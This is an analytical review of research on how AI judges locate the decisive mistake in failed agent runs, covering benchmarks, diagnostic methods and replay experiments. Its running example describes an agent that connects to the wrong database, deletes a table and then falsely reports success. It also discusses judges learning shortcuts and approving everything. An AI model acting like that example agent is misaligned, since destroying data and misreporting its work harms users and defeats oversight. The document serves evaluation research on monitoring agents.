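Labeling a run takes a person about half an hour, so developers would like to have a language model do it. When Zhang and colleagues released Who&When in May 2025, they tested three procedures for this, mainly with GPT-4o. The best one identified the exact decisive step in 14.2% of runs.

### Three ways to search a log

The simplest procedure is to give the judge the whole log in one prompt and ask which step contains the decisive mistake. In the step-by-step procedure, the judge reads the log one step at a time, decides whether each step contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds. In binary search, the judge decides whether the mistake is in the first or second half of the log, then receives only that half and decides again, until one step is left.

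A judge that reads the whole trajectory at once has all the evidence, but it must pick one step out of a long text. On the 58 Who&When runs from a hand-built team of agents, some over 100 steps long, GPT-4o picked the exact step about 4% of the time but came within five steps of it 43% of the time.

The step-by-step judge can focus on one step at a time, but it evaluates each step without the later ones, so it can't check whether the agent went on to repair a mistake. The search also ends at the first step it flags, even if that step is correct. If it wrongly flags 3% of correct steps, its chance of getting past 49 correct steps to a mistake at step 50 is $0.97^{49}$, or about 22%.

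Binary search needs several right answers in a row, because it never returns to a half it has discarded. A run of 156 steps takes up to eight halvings, and a judge that is right 80% of the time at each of the eight would find the step in $0.8^8$, or 17%, of runs. In the database run, the first halving can go wrong because the deletion at step 7 and the error message at step 9 are both in the second half. A judge that chooses the half with the visible damage discards steps 1 to 5, which contain both the wrong connection and the configuration file that proves it wrong.

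Judging step by step had the best average accuracy, 14.2%. This is the unweighted mean of four GPT-4o results: short and long runs, each with and without the task's correct answer in the prompt. On the 126 short runs, which have at most ten steps, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with the answer and 15.3% without it. On the 58 long runs, it scored 7.0% with the answer and 8.8% without it. Weighting by the number of runs gives 16.5%, which is the better figure to compare with later work.

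When a model read the whole run at once, it found the decisive step in about 13% of the short runs, below the 19.1% that Zhang and colleagues report for random guessing. Their baseline looks too high, because these runs average about nine steps and picking a step at random would be right roughly one time in eight. It is safer to conclude that this method did no better than chance.

### Scores with newer models

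Newer models do better on Who&When, but the size of the improvement varies between studies. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the three procedures with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Binary search was now the most accurate, finding the right step in 31.5% to 37.5% of logs, while reading the whole log succeeded in only 14.7% to 17.9%. Qi and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the same 184 logs whole, and it named the right step in 34.8% of them (combining their results for the two parts of the dataset), compared with 14.7% in *DeFA*.

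Most of that gap may come from answers that are off by one step. If an answer one step away also counts, the 14.7% rises to 46.2%. The judge may have numbered the steps differently from the dataset or blamed the message next to the mistake. A difference of ten or even twenty points between two papers may come from the prompt or the numbering, so comparisons within a paper are more reliable.

DeFA, the method Deng and colleagues propose, reached 48.9% to 52.7% on these runs, 7.6 to 9.8 points above the best competing method with each model.

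Accuracy is lower on most of the longer datasets. Rahman and colleagues tested six frontier models on Traverse. The best score for finding the first mistake was 26.8% on failed software runs, 32.3% on failed computer-use runs and 63.2% on failed science runs. The science result comes from only 38 runs, which average 12 steps. Qi and colleagues found a similar contrast on TrajErrBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right step in 52.5% of customer-service runs and 17.4% of coding runs.

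On LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues ran five existing methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best reached 13.2% accuracy, and their own method, Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA), reached 24.1%. On a fixed subset of 200 runs, RCTA scored 27.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. Changing the model raised RCTA's score by at most 4.5 points, while switching from plain reading to RCTA raised these three models' scores by 13 to 20.5 points.

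| Failed runs | Average steps | Best model reading the whole log | Best diagnostic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traverse, science | 12 | 63.2% (GPT-5.5) | |
| Who&When | 22 | 40.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 52.7% (DeFA, GLM-5.2) |
| Traverse, software | 28 | 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | 29 | 52.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 52.8% (TrajDebug, Qwen3-235B) |
| Traverse, computer use | 35 | 32.3% (GPT-5.5) | |
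| TrajErrBench, coding | 120 | 17.4% (three models tied) | 24.4% (TrajDebug, Qwen3-235B) |
| LongRCA Bench, all runs | 156 | 7.6% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 24.1% (RCTA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| LongRCA Bench, 200 runs | 162 | 17.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 31.5% (RCTA, Kimi K3) |

(The two Who&When entries come from different teams. The judges on Traverse also had a harder task, since they did not know whether a run had failed.)

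Models' accuracy should be compared with how often people agree with each other, which is also below 100%. Two students annotating LongRCA named the same step 40.3% of the time, and RCTA's accuracy of 24.1% is more than half that rate. The gap between models and people is much wider on Traverse, because its two annotators agreed on most runs (a kappa of 0.73).

### Why judges miss the step

Length is the obvious suspect. Qi and colleagues sorted runs by length and found that the competing methods fell from between 35% and 50% on the shortest to below 15% on the longest. But long runs also tend to come from harder tasks, and the decline isn't steady. On LongRCA Bench, all six methods did best on the shortest group of runs, yet RCTA rose from 18.6% to 23.6% between the two longest groups. It did best of all on the software-repair runs, which average 287 steps, scoring 38.3% where plain reading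 scored 1.6%. Length seems to hurt a judge that has to take in the raw log much more than one that first retrieves the relevant parts of it. (The software runs also record instructions between agents, which RCTA was built to use.)

In AgentProcessBench, which covers shorter runs, Fan and colleagues measured how often a judge finds the first wrong step or correctly reports that there is none. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 70.0% on HotpotQA, whose runs average fewer than four steps, to 53.2% on GAIA, whose runs average between six and seven. The small model Qwen3-4B fell from 59.2% to 29.2%. Both datasets consist of questions that agents answer by searching for information, but GAIA's are harder, so the drop can't be due to length alone. The measure also favors HotpotQA, where 161 of 250 runs succeeded, compared with 83 on GAIA, because a judge that approves every step gets credit for each run without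 an error.

The trend doesn't hold for the longer runs in AgentProcessBench. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode scored 49.2% on GAIA but 65.6% on customer-service runs, which are about twice as long. For runs of up to about 15 steps, the kind of task appears to matter more than the number of steps.

Long runs also contain more mistakes, most of them harmless. Qi and colleagues had annotators check every step of 50 failed runs. The annotators found an average of 7.62 local errors per run, only one of which was labeled the critical error. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the other 331 errors. Another 6.6% stayed in the run without affecting anything, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision used. The remaining 31.4% persisted to the end. A judge that recognized every error but could not tell which ones mattered would have to choose among more than seven candidates per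 run, on average. If it could also discard the repaired and harmless ones, it would still have to choose among about three.

Judges also miss mistakes because they approve steps too readily. Fan and colleagues found that both the best proprietary judge and the best open one labeled too many steps as correct, especially steps that annotators had labeled neutral. On the database run, a judge that accepts step 3 when in doubt will probably name the deletion at step 7 instead, so leniency leads it to choose too late a step as well as to miss mistakes.

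The best models label individual steps nearly as well as people. Gemini 3 Flash in its reasoning mode matched the final labels on 81.6% of steps. Fan and colleagues had new annotators relabel 100 runs without seeing any model's suggestions, and those annotators matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. But Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of runs. A single wrong label at or before the first error makes that answer wrong.

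Leniency explains much of the difference between judges on Traverse. Claude Opus 4.6 found no mistake in 68% of the failed software runs, so its exact-step accuracy could be at most 32%, and was 7.2%. When it named a step, it was right 23% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro found mistakes in far more of the failed runs, and was right 38% of the time when it named a step.

GPT-5.5 has the opposite fault and usually reports a mistake even when a run is correct. It flagged 82.0% of the failed software runs and 97.8% of the failed computer-use runs, but the published precision figures imply that it also flagged 55% of the correct software runs and 80% of the correct computer-use runs.

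Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it, but this holds up only on their science runs. They measure detection by F1, which combines the share of failures a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are right. On science runs the best judge scored 80.0%, while a judge that flagged every run as a failure would score 54%. On computer-use runs the best judge scored 88.2%, but flagging every run would score 85.7% because three quarters of them are failures. On software runs the best judge scored 69.9%, and flagging every run would score 67.5%. The models barely separated failed runs from correct ones in the computer-use and software domains.

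### How the stronger methods work

Most diagnostic methods replace the single question "which step?" with a series of smaller questions. They differ in what they ask.

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) checks which rules the agent broke. A model first turns the tool descriptions and any written policy into general constraints, then derives more from the task and the run itself. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test that a step passes or fails. Code runs the tests that concern things like numbers or fields in a tool call, and a language model judges the rest. In one example, an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, and the test recounts the options in the tool's response. A judge then reads the list of violations, with evidence for each, alongside the log before picking a step.

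For the database run, the configuration file at step 2 would yield the constraint that every connection must use the address labeled "test". Code can check this by comparing two strings, and the connection at step 3 fails the check. The approach works less well when the mistake, such as a poor choice of where to start, breaks no rule anyone could write down.

On 29 retail customer-service runs with a written policy, the best version of AgentRx raised exact-step accuracy from 32.2% to 54.0%, or about six more runs. Barke and colleagues picked that version after trying several on the same runs, so the result probably somewhat overstates the gain. On 44 web and file tasks, AgentRx did no better than a judge without the list, and adding the violations to the judge's prompt lowered accuracy from 31.8% to 25.0%. However, a version that generated constraints one step at a time raised accuracy from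 42.0% to 46.9% on the 27 of these runs with at most 50 steps.

A judge with a list of violations must still decide which of them mattered. To do this, TrajDebug, the method of Qi and colleagues, follows each error to the end of the run. It accepts an error only if the judge can quote both the wrong commitment and the passage it contradicts. It then groups errors that contradict the same passage and checks whether the agent later corrected each group and whether the group left a lasting effect. A lasting effect can be an irreversible change, a violation that is still there at the end, or a repair that took more than half the run. TrajDebug discards errors without a lasting effect, and a model chooses among the rest.

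In the database run, the agent's note that it has connected to the test database contradicts the label in the configuration file. The agent never corrects this error, and the deletion makes it irreversible, so it stays on the list with step 3 as its origin. The false report at step 10 also stays, because it contradicts the error message at step 9. A mistyped folder name that the agent fixed in the next command would come off the list. When Qi and colleagues removed this stage, accuracy on coding runs fell from 24.4% to 16.3%, slightly below the same model's accuracy when it only read the log.

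*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces errors backward through the steps that depend on them. A model first writes down how the task should go. It sees the task, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps between, so the agents' reasoning can't mislead it. It then summarizes the log in blocks, marks suspicious steps, and labels how each later one relates to the earlier ones. A step may build on an earlier step, repeat it, correct it, be unrelated to it, or introduce a new error. Another label marks results that no later step uses.

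The deletion at step 7 builds on the connection at step 3, so the search moves back from the damage to its source. If the agent had corrected the address at step 5, step 3 would no longer be a candidate. FALAT keeps the three strongest candidates and uses a model to assess whether correcting each one would have produced the right result. The model reasons from the log, without rerunning the agent. FALAT then takes the earliest candidate that passes and compares it with its neighbors up to two steps away. Its best scores on Who&When were 46.0% on the short runs and 29.1% on the long ones, each with a different model.

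RCTA is designed for teams in which one agent gives instructions to another. It divides the log into segments, has a model summarize each one and propose suspicious steps, and then retrieves the original text of those steps. For each suspicious step, it also retrieves the relevant earlier instruction, if the log contains one. The judge compares the step with the instruction to see whether the instruction already contained the error. If a planner had told the database agent to use the wrong address, RCTA should identify the planner's message as the mistake.

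Zhang and colleagues could not show which part of RCTA is responsible for its lead. Removing any one of its four components lowered accuracy on the 200-run subset by 1.5 to 6 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Retrieving instructions made a difference only on the 41 runs where the root cause was an instruction.

DeFA combines several of these ideas. It records which earlier results each step uses, then traces where suspicious steps got their information and how they affected later steps. It gives the judge the resulting graph of how the failure spread. If the log is long, the judge reads the steps in that graph in full and only a summary of the rest of the run.

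Much of the benefit of these methods may come from getting a long log into a form the judge can handle, with more sophisticated reasoning about causes adding less. In FALAT, removing the layered summaries lowered accuracy on the short Who&When runs by 10.3 points, more than twice the drop from removing the dependency labels. In TrajDebug, cutting the log off at a fixed length instead of compressing it lowered accuracy on customer-service runs from 52.8% to 20.0%. RCTA's largest drop also came from removing the material it retrieves from the log.

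### Winning on one dataset, losing on another

FALAT has the sharpest reversal, coming last of six methods on LongRCA Bench at 2.8%. The same team ran it on Who&When with the same model, where it scored at least 30%, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the low score. On the 200-run subset, switching from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Kimi K3 raised FALAT's score from 2.5% to 18.0%, a much larger gain than RCTA's. FALAT makes a long chain of judgments, and a long run gives a weaker model more chances to make a mistake that breaks the chain.

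AgentRx did well in its developers' customer-service test, but it did worse than plain reading in Qi and colleagues' test. With the same model used for both methods, AgentRx named the right step in 36.3% of customer-service runs and plain reading in 42.8%. On coding runs, the scores were 5.8% and 17.4%. CHIEF, which builds a causal graph of the run, scored even lower on coding, at 2.3%. However, in Deng and colleagues' tests on Who&When, AgentRx beat all three basic procedures with each of the three models.

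Qi and colleagues tested TrajDebug on seven sets of runs, where it had the best average accuracy and came first on five. But on the long Who&When runs, Claude Opus 4.6 reading the whole log found the decisive step in 16 runs (27.6%), compared with 13 (22.4%) for TrajDebug. On customer service, TrajDebug beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by one run out of 400. TrajDebug was using an older open model there, so the fair comparison is with that model simply reading the log, which TrajDebug beat by ten points. A developer might still reasonably prefer the stronger model and the simpler prompt.

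Some of these reversals reflect different definitions of the decisive mistake, and others reflect small samples. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the agent did not recover, and on one Who&When run they reject the official label because the agent had worked around the labeled problem. A method tuned to their definition would lose points on Who&When for an answer they consider right.

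Artificial errors are another reason to distrust a single benchmark. Who&When Pro consists of runs, averaging fewer than eight steps, into which researchers inserted mistakes. On 300 of these runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 scored 80.3%, while the same model reading the whole log scored 69.7%. On the naturally failed runs of Who&When, DeFA scored 52.7% and the whole-log reading scored 17.9%. The numbering problem may exaggerate the gap between the two methods on Who&When, but DeFA's own drop is large enough to show that success on inserted errors does little to predict success on natural ones.

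### Training a model to find the step

Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier, Scout, for this task, using 1,904 software and computer-use runs in which every step was labeled correct or incorrect. The labels came without explanations, so the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels and had it write a step-by-step analysis, repeating this until its verdicts matched the labels. Scout first learned to imitate these analyses. It then wrote its own, and reinforcement learning rewarded those whose verdicts agreed with the labels.

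The design of the reward shows how easily a judge can learn to approve everything. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that Scout leaves alone and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it catches. Suppose a failed run has 30 steps, 3 of them wrong. If Scout approves all 30, then $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0$, and the average of the two is a respectable 0.5. The product is zero. Rahman and colleagues therefore use the product:

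$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v,$$

where $v$ is 1 if Scout is right about whether the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. A judge that catches two of the three wrong steps and leaves 24 of the 27 correct ones alone gets $0.7 \times 0.89 \times 0.67 + 0.3 = 0.71$. On a run without mistakes, the product is replaced by 1 if Scout approves every step and 0 if it doesn't. The term $v$ gives Scout something to learn from before it can find any individual mistake.

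Rahman and colleagues say Scout locates the first mistake better than the frontier judges on 258 held-out runs, and that this skill carries over to science runs, which Scout never saw in training. They give no accuracy for Scout in either case, so the size of the advantage and the extent of the transfer are unclear. In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 AgentProcessBench runs, and its accuracy on individual steps in the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

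AgenTracer, a verifier with 8 billion parameters, was trained on artificial examples. According to Deng and colleagues, its developers made them by replaying runs with changes and by injecting faults. An injected fault has a known position, so no annotator has to look for it. AgenTracer scored 37.3% on the short Who&When runs and 20.7% on the long ones, according to developer figures cited by Rafi and colleagues. Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, scored 5.6% and 3.5%. Since the failures in Who&When arose naturally, AgenTracer must have learned something that applies beyond artificial errors. It scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4, but newer general models have scored higher. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 46.8% and 27.6% just by reading the log.

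The published results for Scout concern a different use, in which a verifier chooses which of an agent's several attempts at a task to keep. Rahman and colleagues had Scout score each attempt by its probability of being correct and kept the one with the highest score. On Terminal-Bench, this raised the success rate to 90.2%, compared with 81.8% without Scout. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified (78.0%, up from 75.6%) and on the science tasks of BixBench (53.2%, up from 50.1%). When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts, the success rate was 84.3% on Terminal-Bench and 75.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

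These are good results for a 4-billion-parameter model, but the margins are only a few tasks. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, one of the agents solved 76.8% of tasks in a single attempt, so Scout's lead is about six tasks out of 500. Scout's training runs also came from the same two families of benchmarks. Rahman and colleagues kept the 258 held-out runs separate from training, but they don't describe a similar check for the tasks in the selection test. Choosing an attempt also requires only a verdict on the whole run, so Scout could be good at it without being able to identify which step went wrong.

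## Do the steps that raters name cause the failures?

Exact-step accuracy compares a model's judgment with an annotator's. If both name step 3 of the database run, the model gets credit, although nobody has checked whether the run would have gone better without that step. Both could have picked a step that looks bad but didn't cause the failure.

Replaying the run can test whether the step a rater named caused the failure. To test a label on step 3, we restore the files and databases to their state after step 2, let the agent continue thirty times, and count the successes. Then we do the same from the state after step 3. In the constructed run, about 24 of the thirty continuations from before step 3 would succeed, compared with about 9 of the thirty from after it, so step 3 greatly lowered the agent's chance of success. If a rater had named step 5, where the agent only looks at some columns,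 the counts from before and after that step would be about equal.

### Labels on real coding runs

In October 2026, Shen and colleagues published such a test for coding agents. Their main agent, the open model Qwen3.6-27B, made eight attempts at each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. Shen and colleagues chose failures only from the 21 tasks it solved two to six times.

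To rebuild a state, they started a fresh container and repeated the recorded commands one by one, comparing every output and the set of changed files with the original. They ignored differences in details such as timestamps but dropped a run at the first real difference. That left 47 failed runs from 18 of the 21 tasks. The agent continued from points along these runs 15,576 times, about 331 times per run, each time with only the steps left from its original limit of 100.

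Four OpenAI models then read each run and tried to identify the first mistake. They used Rahman and colleagues' prompt, which does not reveal whether the run failed. The models gave 188 answers, reporting no mistake in 26 and naming a step in 162. A person with a software-engineering background and the model Claude Opus 5.5 each labeled 30 of the runs using the same definition, also without knowing the outcomes.

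| Rater | Failed runs | Before the steepest drop | At the steepest drop | Later, up to the point of no return | After the point of no return | "No mistake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47 | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| OpenAI o3 | 47 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
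| Person | 30 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

Only 7 of the four judges' 162 labels fall on the step with the steepest drop in the chance of success. That step is hard to match because the chance fell gradually in most of these runs. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeats of their measurement, they recovered the exact step only 28% of the time, so even a perfect rater would often miss the measured step.

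The success rates on either side of a labeled step are better evidence, since they don't depend on where the steepest drop is. Shen and colleagues measured them for 95 distinct labeled steps, with at least 16 restarts on each side. The success rate did not fall at 64 of these steps (67%), fell by less than 0.2 at 27, and fell by 0.2 or more at only 4.

Sixteen restarts can miss a small drop. If a step cuts the agent's chances of success from 40% to 30%, the measured rate will fail to drop about a third of the time. Some of the 64 steps therefore probably did a little harm. But a drop from 50% to 20% would be missed only about one time in twenty, so few of the steps the judges labeled can have hurt the agent's chances much.

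One run on a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib shows how a careful reader can miss the important step. At step 5 the agent was reading the code for subfigures, and 9 of 32 restarts from there succeeded. At step 6 it decided that a different class must handle the spacing and searched for that class. None of 32 restarts after that step succeeded. The search command was harmless, and three judges named step 17, where the agent first wrote out its wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth judge named step 49, a test run that passed.

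In 35 of the 47 runs, the steepest drop came at or before the agent's first edit to a file. In most of these steps, the agent only read something. Edits made up 31% of the judges' labels but only 6% of the steepest drops.

Only 88 of the labels (54%) come after the steepest drop in success rate. Shen and colleagues classify 81% as symptoms, but their category also includes labels before that drop if the success rate did not fall at the labeled step. The 81% figure therefore exaggerates how late the judges are. On runs with an explicit failure signal, such as a crash report, 3 of 138 labels were within one step of the first signal, so the judges were not simply looking for error messages.

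All four judges did better than chance. Shen and colleagues calculated the share of a run's total loss that falls within one step of the step a rater names. The share was 16% for the two GPT-6 judges, 9% for GPT-5.5 and 5% for o3, compared with 4% for a random step. Always naming the agent's first edit scored 7%, which is better than o3.

The person scored 14%, slightly below the GPT-6 judges, though on fewer runs. Two of the person's 23 labels fell on the steepest drop and 18 came after it. Ten labels were at steps that Shen and colleagues had measured both before and after, and five of those steps showed no drop. The person and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer on half of the 30 runs, more often than either agreed with any of the judges. Raters can evidently agree with each other without naming a step that caused a drop.

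A weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, gave a similar result on 60 failed runs and 20,720 continuations. The judges named the steepest drop in 14 of 240 answers, and the success rate did not fall at 63% of the labels. However, these measurements partly reflect the shrinking number of steps the agent had left. It ran out of steps in 58% of its continuations, and when Shen and colleagues restored the full step limit on ten of the runs, the steepest drop moved later in all ten.

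### Restarting at the named step

If a label marks the step where a run went wrong, that step should be a good point to abandon the run and start over. Shen and colleagues compared the judges' labels with a restart point based on measured success rates. The restart point is the first step at which a fresh attempt, limited to the remaining steps, would succeed at least 10 percentage points more often than continuing.

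| Where the agent restarts | Expected success, failed runs only | Expected success, all runs on these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 44% |
| Measured restart point | 29% | 57% |
| Steepest drop | 26% | 56% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 32% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra's label | 32% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5's label | 16% | 36% |
| OpenAI o3's label | 12% | 41% |
| Always at step 10 | 37% | 37% |

Over all runs, restarting at the measured point raises the success rate by 13 percentage points, while restarting at the step named by any of the judges lowers it. But the comparison favors the measured point. Shen and colleagues have success curves only for failed runs, and they assume that a policy based on those curves never restarts a run that was about to succeed. The judges have to identify such runs themselves, and they do it badly. Each GPT-6 judge reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, and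 restarting because of those reports turns some successes into failures.

On the failed runs alone, the GPT-6 labels did slightly better than the measured restart point, and restarting every run at step 10 did best. Once a run is certain to fail, the most important thing is to restart while enough steps remain for a new attempt. The GPT-6 judges lose overall because they can't tell failing runs from successful ones. The two older judges also restart too late, after 39 and 44 steps on average.

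Shen and colleagues then restarted the 30 runs that had a measured restart point, making eight fresh attempts at each. These attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. In 13 of the runs the restart point was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same thing, and the published counts show no gain (26% for restarting, 27% for continuing). The benefit came from the other 17 runs, where fresh attempts succeeded 49% of the time, compared with an estimated 25% for continuing.

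### What a high benchmark score can hide

Replay can also test the labels that benchmarks treat as correct. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first reread the labels of 29 Who&When runs and found 14 uncertain. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In seven of the 14, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the labeled step.

A rater can sometimes match the labels without reading the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested rules such as "always name the last step". That rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of customer-service runs from the benchmark τ-bench.

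These scores mostly reflect how Naagarajan and Streif labeled the runs. The agents seldom ruin the task with a destructive action. They usually stop early and hand the customer over to a human. The labeling rule places the decisive mistake in such runs at the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

Positional rules do much worse on Who&When, where people chose the labels. Always naming the first step is right on 15.9% of the short runs, and always naming the last is right on 12.1% of the long ones. The best result on the long runs in the original Who&When paper was still lower, at about 9%. Naagarajan and Streif checked ten published results on this benchmark, and six beat the best positional rule by more than chance would explain. The strongest was RAFFLES, with 51.6% on the short runs. Some methods clearly use the content of the run, but a score of 15% on the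 short runs doesn't show that a method does, since always naming the first step scores slightly higher.

Naagarajan and Streif also measured how many failures have a decisive step that replay can verify. On τ-bench, they tested whether taking the correct actions from each point in the run would still produce the right final database. The decisive step is the agent's earliest change after which those actions would no longer produce it. In the constructed run this is step 7, because a competent agent could still have switched databases after step 3. This is a stricter point of no return because it depends on what any agent could still achieve rather than what this one would probably do.

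| Failed runs | Agent | Runs | Share with a verifiable decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Mistral-24B | 30 | 0% |
| τ-bench, retail | Llama-3.1-8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |
| τ-bench, airline | Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| τ²-bench, retail | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |

Agents can make mistakes even when the share is 0%. For example, an agent that gives up on a solvable task has made a mistake, but the task is still solvable when it stops. On failures that do have a verified step, the positional rules fall to near chance. The two airline rows show that the share also varies between agents on the same kind of task, so it isn't a fixed property of a benchmark.

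Inserting errors into runs makes the labels less uncertain, because the researchers know where each error is. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replay the start of a successful run exactly, insert an error, and let the run continue. They built 12,326 failed runs this way and, according to *ReCast*, kept only errors that turned a success into a failure. This is better causal evidence than a reader's opinion, but an inserted error could still be harmless and the agent could fail afterward by bad luck. Ruling that out requires repeating the continuation with and without the error.

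The inserted errors are easy to recognize. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the two text-based agent systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. They trained a word-frequency classifier that scores each step separately, so it cannot compare a claim with earlier evidence. Using only the reasoning, it found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of the other. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of the 311 runs when given each run in full.

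Those 311 runs contain an even simpler clue. The agent's steps include no reasoning after the inserted error, so naming the last step with reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When they added plausible reasoning after the error and left the error unchanged, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, the two general models they tested on the same change, lost 4 and 9. The fine-tuned models had learned to find where the reasoning stops, which would not help on a real failure.

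Another dataset, AFTraj, contains both inserted and natural failures. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that sees only the current turn each got 50.3% of its 163 failures right, but that tie depends on the mix of failures. On inserted errors, the classifier scored 65.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 48.1%. On natural ones, the classifier scored 20.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5%. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since all the coding failures in the test had inserted errors.

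### Other ways to intervene on a step

Restarting the agent from just before and just after a step measures how much the step reduced its chance of success. Several methods change the step instead, and they can produce different results on the same run.

In Ma and colleagues' study of teams of agents, a model proposes a faulty step and writes a new instruction or plan to replace it. The researchers restore the team to that point, make the change and run it three times. They count the proposal as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction in at least two runs but make little progress. They count all other proposals as partly validated or inconclusive.

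Ma and colleagues tested 171 proposals on tasks from Who&When. They validated 27 (16%) and refuted 31. Another 105 were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. In one case, a browsing agent told to jump to the bottom of a web page had no tool for doing so and scrolled down one screen instead. This failed repair revealed the missing tool more clearly than naming any step would have. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and fixed the handling of PDF files, three previously inconclusive tasks became solvable.

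Ma and colleagues' main experiments have no comparison in which the team restarts without a change. This matters when an agent would often succeed on a rerun anyway. In the database run, the agent has an 80% chance of success from step 1, so even after a pointless edit to that step, it would succeed in at least two of three runs about 90% of the time. The problem is probably small on the Who&When tasks, where the team failed 52 of 57 at the first attempt. It could be larger on a set of 45 easier tasks, where the team failed 26 and Ma and colleagues validated 35% of the proposals.

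In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a model write three small corrections for each step, and hold the step responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). However, they executed the corrected run only on a set of Python exercises, which account for 201 of the repairs. The other 354 rest on a model's prediction of what would have happened.

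Changing a step can make a failed run succeed even if the original step wasn't a mistake. For example, a model could rewrite step 1 of the database run so that the agent immediately connects to the test database and deletes the right table. The run would then succeed, although the original step, listing the project's files, was a good first step. Bonagiri and colleagues prefer the smallest edit that works, which should make such cases less common but can't rule them out.

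Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, has the same agent choose again at a given step and continue from there. An early step can appear important under this method only because the agent also redoes every later step. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again still makes a detectable difference. In the database run, the success rate is 80% when the agent chooses again at steps 1 to 3, 30% at steps 4 to 7, and zero afterward. Shah's rule picks step 7, although the steepest drop comes after step 3. Step 7 is the right answer for someone who wants to know the last point at which a warning could have helped.

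Shah has a second calculation for failures that require two mistakes together. It averages each step's effect over many combinations of other steps that stay fixed or happen again, a technique from game theory known as the Shapley value. In an artificial example with two equally responsible steps, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated both methods only on artificial examples whose causes were known in advance, and tools with real side effects are outside their scope. (*ReplayRCA* (2026) also uses replay, to compare diagnosis after a run with oversight during it.)

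All of these methods need a restored state that behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that identical-looking snapshots can agree with each other and still diverge from the live run. They found no measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs in the papers on DoVer, CausalFlow, Who&When Pro and Causal Agent Replay. Rebuilding the state by repeating the recorded actions matched the live run in all 24 of their test states when both used the same random seed. Shen and colleagues rebuild states this way and check each output, so an unnoticed difference is less likely in their study than in one that relies on snapshots without checking them.

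### When a label is right anyway

A step can be wrong even if it hardly changes the agent's chance of success. An agent that nearly always checks the database address before deleting anything is only slightly more likely to fail after connecting to the wrong database. The connection is still an error, and it would be a serious one for an agent without that habit.

A step can also be wrong after the run can no longer succeed, as with the false report at step 10 of the database run. At least 43 of the judges' 162 labels are on steps after the measured point of no return. Some of those steps may be real mistakes.

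This justifies calling a step wrong, but it does not fully justify the answers in this experiment. The prompt defined an error as one that "directly contributes to a wrong outcome" or prevents a correct solution. A mistake made when the agent has no realistic chance of success left contributes little to the outcome. By the same definition, a judge that finds an error in a successful run is mistaken, even if the work it flagged was clumsy.

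The measured values are also an imperfect standard because they describe one agent with one step limit. For the main agent, 31% of continuations used up their remaining steps. When Shen and colleagues repeated part of the measurement on ten runs with a full step limit, the steepest drop moved later in four of them. A run can therefore look as if it has already failed when the agent only needed more steps. A stronger agent might also recover from a state where this one never does.

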